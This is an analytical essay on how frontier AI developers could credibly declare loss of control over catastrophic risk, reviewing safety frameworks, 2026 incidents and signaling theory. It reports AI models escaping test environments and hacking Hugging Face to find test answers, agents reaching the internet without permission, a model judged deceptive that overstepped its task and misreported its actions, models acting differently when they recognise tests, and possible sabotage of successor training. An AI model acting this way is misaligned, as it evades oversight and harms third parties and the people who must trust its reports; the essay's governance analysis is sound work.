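# How a frontier AI developer could credibly declare that it no longer controls its risk

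## How frontier developers say they keep risk under control

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they measure and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

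A framework amounts to an ongoing claim that catastrophic risk is under control. A developer may one day find that this claim no longer holds for one of its models, or that it can no longer tell. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta contain some elements of a formal declaration that this has happened, but they do not explicitly provide for one.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), catastrophic harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The most familiar way a model could contribute to such harm is by guiding someone with ordinary scientific training through making a biological or chemical weapon. A model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws by itself could also do so by attacking many targets at once.

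The companies also worry about AI systems that act against the people who run them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off a consequential AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a less visible form, in which AI systems used inside an AI company tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. A developer in that position might keep reporting low risk in good faith.

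### From thresholds to safeguards

The frameworks are based on an if-then rule. The developer picks a dangerous capability in advance and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place (security against theft, filters, monitoring, limits on access) before it proceeds with the model.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires tighter security during development and protection against misuse before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering process through connected laboratory equipment without human involvement. At that level OpenAI also wants safeguards against the risk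 during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) worked in much the same way, except that if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. That seems the right place for the burden of proof, but the rule gets harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

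The most demanding way to show that risk is under control is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing and deploying AI models. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".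 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that under these guidelines each senior reviewer can veto a run, and a run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alarm in time. The guidelines also call for telling affected third parties about a serious incident as soon as possible, and the public after the investigation ends.

### When the safeguards fall short

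Anthropic gave the most detailed answer in version 2.2. If a model needed the stronger safeguards called ASL-3 and the company could not put them in place at once, it would first look for stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model that was equally or more capable until the required security was ready. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

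Under its framework, OpenAI does not release a model it rates High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it rates a model Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The word "specified" is a little odd, because specifying a safeguard is easier than building one, but the framework elsewhere requires that the safeguards work.

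Meta says it will continue developing a model that reaches the company's critical level only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels. It promises to restrict access to the weights of such a model, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

These clauses cover what a company must do with its model in more detail than what it must tell anybody else. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would notify the US government when a model needed more than the baseline protections, but that notice would report a dangerous capability, not a failed safeguard. Meta goes further in one respect by promising to update a model's published preparedness report promptly when circumstances materially alter the earlier risk assessment. It will also give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, "as appropriate".

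Stelling and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100%, with firm commitments such as "we will" scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider". The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

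The study's results on commitments to outsiders are mostly under governance, which includes external transparency. Combining the best practices in that area would give a score of 75%, while the median is 20%. Most companies use discretionary wording for important steps, such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. This is a serious gap, because a developer can hardly announce that it has exceeded a limit it never stated. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account. Outsiders can hardly use them to predict what a company will do or to determine later whether it kept its word.

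The study has limits. It grades companies' documents rather than their conduct, so it could underrate a careful company that writes little or overrate a careless one that writes well. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

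### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic presented version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, splits that commitment in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The other lists "industry-wide recommendations", the measures Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if every developer took them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

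The difference is largest for the most advanced systems. Once AI can double the pace of AI progress, the recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that its products and stolen weights would not make even users backed by the most capable states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that point is to do ambitious security research, log its AI development comprehensively, check its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on all of it. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. This is close to an advance declaration that it no longer controls its risk, though it doesn't refer to a particular model.

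Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses the lead. It also promises to delay them when every competitor at that level can make such an argument, until it matches their safeguards. Williams and Freund report a further argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to conclude that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one brought expensive safeguards or even a pause.

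Williams and Freund also argue against the change. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies deployment, it will not get the same reaction. On balance, they still favour the new version, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and prefer an honest policy to one that nobody follows. That is a reasonable verdict on the policy as a whole, but the effect on a declaration is more mixed, since an admission that has milder consequences for the company is easier to make and also easier to ignore.

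Three revisions followed. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance, the power to request outside review of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (May 26, 2026), the latest on Anthropic's list as of mid-2026, adjusted the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updates between regular reports.

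OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is overdue for revision. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, and *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that it had paused some frontier training. By early December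 2026, the company had apparently not published the new text. A separate compliance document, which OpenAI (2026) issued in May to meet Californian and European law, leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's argument about rivals depends on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk that a developer's own systems pose with safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk that the developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose.

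In an invented example, two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. If A's model were the only one in the world, the chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe in a given year would be 2%. The same is true of B's. With both on the market, the chance is only slightly higher, at 2.2%, because an attacker needs just one of them. A's absolute risk is 2%, and its marginal risk is 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 percentage points. If A had set itself a limit of 1%, its absolute risk would be well over the limit, but its marginal risk would be well under it.

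B can run the same calculation, so each company can truthfully argue that stopping alone would barely help. Yet if both stopped, the whole 2.2% risk would vanish. The two marginal figures add up to only 0.4 points, and neither includes the other 1.8 points.

The figures above assume that attackers can switch from one model to the other, which doesn't apply to the risk that A's systems escape A's own control. If A and B each have an independent 2% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 3.96%. A's marginal risk is then 1.96 percentage points, nearly the same as its absolute risk. A developer that cites its rivals to excuse a possible loss of control therefore needs a further argument, such as that its presence at the frontier makes those rivals safer.

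### The nearest promises to a declaration

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that could pose significant further risk. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks certain models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own marginal contribution to those risks is small.

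If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is low, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it explicitly.

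An earlier version of the admission appeared in a footnote to version 2.2. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 moved the acknowledgement from that exceptional case into regular reporting, which makes it much more likely that Anthropic will one day have to write it.

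The acknowledgement still falls well short of an alarm. Anthropic decides what counts as "significant", with no numerical threshold. The next regular report may be months away, although the company must publish a discussion within 30 days of finding that a new internal model falls within scope. The acknowledgement also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

OpenAI's promise is narrower and in one way stricter. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that risk. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim. Lowering the requirements without disclosing it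 would therefore break the framework. But this clause applies only when another developer has released such a system. If OpenAI's own safeguards stopped working with no rival involved, a different clause would commit the company to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards suffice, and that clause does not require it to tell anyone outside the company.

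## What it means to say that risk is no longer controlled

None of these clauses gives a developer a way to announce that its own controls are no longer good enough. A declaration is a developer's formal statement that it can no longer keep a named catastrophic risk within its own stated limit, or can no longer show that it is doing so.

"Formal" means that the company speaks in its own name, so employees' fears, even well-founded ones, are not a declaration. The risk has to be a particular one, such as a model carrying out large cyberattacks without instructions, and not AI in general. The limit is the one the developer had published when it reached its finding, so the company cannot loosen the limit afterwards and then report that the risk is within it. "No longer" refers to the company's claim in its safety framework that it controls the risk. A company that never had good evidence for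 that claim is in the same position as one that has lost that evidence.

Losing control of a risk is different from losing control of an AI system. If thieves copy a model's weights and remove its protections, the developer has lost control of the risk even if the model does exactly what its new users ask. Conversely, a model might escape a test environment for an hour without making a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

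### Four conditions a developer might report

When a developer discovers that one of its safeguards has failed, whether it should declare that it no longer controls its risk depends on which safeguards still work, because developers layer them so that one can fail without disaster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An article on Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged a concern that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

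Once the filters were running, an incident report was enough for the gap. Anthropic would have had to declare that it no longer controlled the risk if it had found the gap, could not close it and had nothing else that kept the risk within its limit. A known failure therefore counts as a loss of control only while it remains open and the other safeguards do not make up for it. The worry about undiscovered gaps is separate because it concerns what Anthropic can show.

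A developer that can no longer show that its safeguards work should say so, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. However, a developer that has not shown this may still be able to. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) held this view even in an updated review that took expected revisions to the report into account.

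Such a verdict might only mean that Anthropic had argued its case badly. The developer should then have a chance to make a better argument, using evidence it already has or can quickly collect. If the new argument still falls short of the developer's own standard, the developer cannot show that the risk is within the limit.

When a model acts outside its limits, that is evidence about the safeguards, but not in itself a reason for a declaration. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to MacRumors (2026). If one such event were enough, three leading developers would have had to make declarations within a few weeks of each other. Perhaps they should have, but the events differed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* explains that Anthropic's models had internet access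 because somebody had given it to them by accident, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of their test environment. Anthropic's case points to a badly prepared test, and OpenAI's to a barrier that the models could defeat. Such an event should be grounds for a declaration when the model got past a safeguard that the developer relies on to prevent a catastrophe, and the developer cannot show that another safeguard would hold.

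A developer should not count its risk as uncontrolled just because other companies offer equally capable models and the danger would be much the same if it shut down tomorrow. This is a fact about the industry, and it can be true while the developer's own systems are well within its limit. A small marginal risk also does not excuse a developer that is over its limit, such as developer A with its 2% risk and 1% limit.

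Rivals can, however, weaken developer A's safeguards. Suppose a competitor releases a model that is very good at writing prompts that get past filters. Attackers could use it against A's model, and the absolute risk from A's model might then rise above A's limit even though A had changed nothing. A should declare the breach no matter who caused it, because A's own limit is the one that matters.

### How it differs from other announcements

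An incident report describes an event that has usually ended, while a declaration describes a continuing state. Readers of an incident report may still not know whether the event could happen again the next day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

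Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to what is needed, because they assess a continuing state. A report that put a risk above the company's limit would contain a declaration that the risk is no longer controlled. But that declaration might have to wait for the next report, and it could appear deep inside a very long document. When a report rates every risk as low, the company is claiming control, and outsiders should test that claim.

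A capability announcement describes what a model can do, leaving safeguards aside. On September 3, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It released the model the same day because it judged its safeguards strong enough. If that judgement was right, the capability had become dangerous but the risk was still within the limit.

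General warnings are easier to distinguish from a declaration that risk is no longer controlled. In a policy statement, OpenAI cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" over the rapid rise of machine intelligence. The company also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI thought its own systems had exceeded any limit.

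Product delays are more confusing, because delaying a release for safety reasons may be how a company keeps a risk under control. Staff may also go on using the model during the delay. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was about the release, but the more important news for a declaration was that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

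### Is missing evidence enough?

A developer could be required to declare that a risk is no longer controlled only when it believes the risk is over its limit (a belief standard), or whenever it cannot show that the risk is within the limit (an evidence standard). The choice already matters in practice because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave differently elsewhere. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that this only partly undermines its assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could undermine them far more, especially if the model really is dangerous. A developer that came to agree with thezvi might still believe that its model was probably safe, in which case it would have to make a declaration under the evidence standard but not under the belief standard.

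The case for the evidence standard starts from the developer's claim, in its framework, that it keeps the risk low and has grounds for saying so. If it no longer has those grounds, the claim is misleading even if the risk happens to be low. One could object that the company promises only to keep the risk low, not to show its grounds. However, OpenAI accepted the burden of proof in its rule on releases, and Anthropic did so in its rule on thresholds until February 2026.

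A further premise is that firm evidence of danger tends to come too late. This is less certain than people sometimes suggest, because harmless or minor failures can give warning of a catastrophe. But a company may not recognise these warnings, and it can hold the evidence for some time before anybody with authority believes that a system is unsafe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of the company's teams observed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, almost two months before the company understood how serious the behaviour was.

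Beliefs are also hard to check. METR could examine Anthropic's argument about automated research and judge it inadequate, but it could not examine what Anthropic's leaders privately thought. A company that has to act only on its beliefs has a reason not to investigate too closely, much like the problem that Williams and Freund reported in Anthropic's old policy. The evidence standard does not remove this temptation, since the company still judges its own evidence first, but it does produce a written argument that an outside assessor can challenge.

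The last premise is that an unnecessary declaration would embarrass a company and lose it money, while a missing one could lead to thousands of deaths. It therefore seems right to accept a good many false alarms, but only while people still listen to them. This condition raises a serious objection to the evidence standard. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so if the standard required proof, every developer would have to make a declaration all the time, and people would learn nothing from the declarations.

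Some invented figures make the problem clearer. Imagine 1,000 assessments of frontier models, in 100 of which the risk really is over the limit.

| Standard for a declaration | Declarations in the 100 bad cases | Declarations in the 900 sound cases | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot prove safety | 100 | 855 | 10% |
| The developer cannot meet its own published standard | 90 | 180 | 33% |
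| The developer believes that the risk is over the limit | 30 | 9 | 77% |

If developers had to declare whenever they couldn't prove safety, listeners would learn little from a declaration, since they already knew that one case in ten was bad. If developers declared only when they believed risk was no longer controlled, listeners could take each declaration very seriously, but 70 of the 100 bad cases would go undeclared. A standard between these two catches most of the bad cases, and each declaration more than triples the probability that listeners should assign to something being wrong.

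OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that such a standard can exist in practice. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk for release. OpenAI had answered the question about its own threshold within 25 days, with test results to support the answer, whereas a developer whose only standard was proof of safety would still have been waiting for that proof.

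The reply's weakness is that companies choose their own limits. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards back up those refusals. But OpenAI's framework gives no figure for what would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so only OpenAI judges whether 91.5% is enough. Companies can also change a limit that has become inconvenient. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

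The evidence standard is still the better one, but it works only for companies whose limits are specific enough that one can tell when they aren't met. A developer should also say whether it knows that the risk is over the limit or cannot tell, because listeners might otherwise assume the worse of the two.

### Claude Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and offered it to selected companies. According to MacRumors, the reason was the model's potential to exploit software vulnerabilities as well as find them. Anthropic reported a dangerous capability and kept it from most people, which is a sensible way to stay within a limit.

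It did not say what the limit was. Even in its August Risk Report, Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, which thezvi found odd.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether the model might act against the people running it. The report is dated April 7, and Anthropic clarified several passages three days later. One clarification was that its red-teamers, who deliberately try to defeat safeguards, had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole of it. This is a modest correction, but monitoring is how a developer would catch a misbehaving model, so it matters how much of the system the testers had tried to break.

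### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

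In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and listed the repairs it was making. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated the research model involved and restricted access to it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. On August 18, the public still did not know what OpenAI had asked the models to do, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

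OpenAI's fuller account, on August 26, was much franker. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It also admitted that it had not run the monitors it used on much of its other work during these tests. When it tried its newer monitoring system on the records, it found the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. As with Anthropic's filters, the safeguard existed in some form, but nobody had applied it where it was needed.

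Models had clearly acted outside their limits, and safeguards had failed. For a while OpenAI also lacked evidence that the remaining safeguards worked. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. It would not have needed to do this if it had been sure of its barriers. OpenAI has a better case for its released products, because it later concluded from tests that their safeguards would have prevented the breach.

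In substance, OpenAI owed the public a declaration, at least about its internal testing. It could have said in late July that it was unable, for the time being, to show that its most capable models would stay inside their test environments. But its own rules left a gap, because they required safeguards against the risks of development itself only at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, and its July statement gave no rating for the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI may therefore have lost control of its models, in the ordinary sense, without exceeding any of its published limits.

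### OpenAI's pause, August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. That pause had apparently ended by then, but the company's largest planned run and much of its work involving Astra were still on hold. Forlini reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

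OpenAI came closer to a declaration in this case than any developer did in the other four. It named a risk, connected it to a threshold in its own framework, and admitted that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed that threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported.

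OpenAI left out the step from capability to risk. It wrote that its standards "must stay ahead" of the risks, and that it wanted to take the time to meet those standards. It never wrote that, for some of its work on Astra, it had been unable to show that it met its own requirements for a Critical model. Readers had to work this out by comparing the admission about Astra with the list of paused work. Even careful readers could get it wrong. Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but OpenAI had written only "may" in its post that day.

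If OpenAI had made a declaration on August 7 and withdrawn it on September 1, it would probably have described its position more accurately than it did in a post about "pacing". A fair defence of its silence is that a company that stops the work that breaks its limit is back within the limit, and may have nothing left to declare. But a pause covers only the work that stops. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, and somebody could still have stolen the model's weights. The defence would also allow any company to stop work quietly and explain itself later or not at all.

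### Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026

Anthropic took the opposite position in the same month. On August 14 it published a Risk Report covering the period to July 15. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development in general. Axios adds that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

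Could Anthropic show that? Its argument, as thezvi sets it out, divides the risk into three parts. One is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The others are severe misalignment that it has missed, either across a broad range of situations or only in particular ones. For each part,

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

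and the total is the sum of the three. Anthropic thought that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, because it would probably have noticed. It was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Its arguments pointed to a total that was very low, and it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. This was a small step towards the kind of admission that a declaration would contain, since Anthropic changed its rating partly because it could rule out less than before.

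thezvi agrees that the risk is probably low for now, but finds little behind Anthropic's view of the situation-dependent part except that its experience so far suggests it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In its own tests, models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites, and Anthropic discovered this only when it went back through its records after the events at OpenAI.

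The claim that no pause was necessary is conditional. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. This does not refute the low risk rating, but it means that a description of the safeguards is poor evidence that they are running. Anthropic also gave outsiders little help in judging how far "low" was from a level at which it would have to pause. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report.

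### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns in internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one in two evaluations, on staying within its authority and on reporting what it had done.

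OpenAI set a standard, tested the model against it and withheld the model when it failed, which is how a safeguard should work. This was a product decision, and OpenAI was right not to present it as anything more. OpenAI appears not to have said how far the model fell short or whether its own staff would keep using it. Staff use is the more important omission, because a deceptive model with access to a company's internal systems could do damage even if it never reached a customer.

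A declaration would be appropriate if OpenAI found that it could no longer train its strongest models to meet the bar. One model's failure to meet it would not be enough to show this.

The table compares the five cases with the four conditions. The last column gives a judgement on whether the developer should have made a declaration.

| Case | Developer knew that a safeguard had failed | Developer could not show that its safeguards worked | Model acted outside its limits | Risk depended on rivals | Declaration due? |
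|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Not reported | In part: testers had attacked only one component of the monitoring | Anthropic identified alignment failures, but restricted the model for its cyber capability | Not the stated reason | No |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Yes | Yes, for internal testing | Yes | No | Yes in substance, but no published limit clearly applied |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Yes, in the July breach | Yes, for some work on Astra | Yes in July, but not Astra | No | Yes, until OpenAI could show that its safeguards were sufficient |
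| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Yes, but Anthropic had repaired it | Disputed | Yes, in tests | Anthropic assessed marginal risk as well as absolute risk | Not on Anthropic's own assessment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not reported | Yes for release, so OpenAI withheld the model | Yes, in tests | No | No |

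## What makes such a declaration believable

If OpenAI had made a declaration in August 2026, governments, customers and rivals would have had to decide whether to believe it. A declaration's credibility is how much it should change the beliefs of a listener who knows the speaker's interests. It depends on how often a company would make the declaration if the risk were uncontrolled, and how often it would do so if the risk were under control.

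Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer no longer controls a certain risk. Developers in that position declare it 60% of the time, and developers that do control the risk declare by mistake 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such developers, 100 have lost control and 60 of those declare. Of the other 900, 45 declare. A listener who hears a declaration should therefore raise the estimate from 10% to 57%:

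0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

Silence is informative too. Of the 895 developers that say nothing, 40 have lost control, so the listener's estimate should fall to about 4.5%.

Now suppose that warnings also serve as publicity, and that developers whose risk is under control issue them 30% of the time. There are then 270 false declarations alongside the 60 true ones, and a declaration raises the estimate only to 18%. Other companies' false alarms have made declarations from developers in real trouble much less believable, even though those developers are as honest as before.

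### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. In their best-known example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, and a listener acts on a best guess of it. Suppose the number is a developer's risk on some scale, and the developer always wants the listener to act as if it were 0.1 lower than it is. The listener then can't rely on exact reports. A developer at 0.5 would claim 0.4, listeners would correct for this, and the developer would lower its claim further. The developer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". If it wants the listener to underestimate the risk by 0.25 or more, the listener can learn nothing from any message.

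The message "above 0.7" is believable because a developer with a much lower risk would not want anyone to believe it. An admission against interest can therefore be somewhat credible even when making it requires no sacrifice, provided that listeners know the direction of the speaker's bias. The ratings in Anthropic's August Risk Report, "low" and "very low", are not admissions of this kind, because every developer would like to have them.

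Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is about people who want to prove something that others cannot see. Employers can't observe ability directly, but a degree can be evidence of it if less able workers find the degree harder to get. A statement or act like this is a costly signal if someone for whom the claim is false would lose more by making it than they would gain from being believed. The loss has to differ between the truthful and the untruthful. A loss that is equally large for everyone mostly discourages people from making the claim, even when it is true.

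Stopping sales probably passes this test in part, because a developer gives up more by stopping if its model is safe than if it is dangerous. Profits from a dangerous model might have been lost anyway to a disaster and lawsuits. But stopping costs little for a company that is falling behind its competitors or has nothing ready to sell, so a listener should ask how much the company had to lose.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause looks like a costly signal of caution, though a smaller one than halting training or existing sales would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has given up revenue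 or much of its commercial lead "at many points", a claim outsiders cannot easily check. He still believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise has little credibility until somebody specifies what would count as coming to believe differently.

### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that, under certain conditions, if a company can prove what it says, listeners should treat its silence as the worst possible news.

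Suppose five developers have annual risks of causing a catastrophe of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its own figure. If all of them kept quiet, a listener would assume the average, 3%, for each. The developers at 1% and 2% would therefore rather publish. The average of the remaining three is then 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5%, so the developer at 4% publishes. Only the developer at 5% is still silent, and listeners can infer its risk from its silence.

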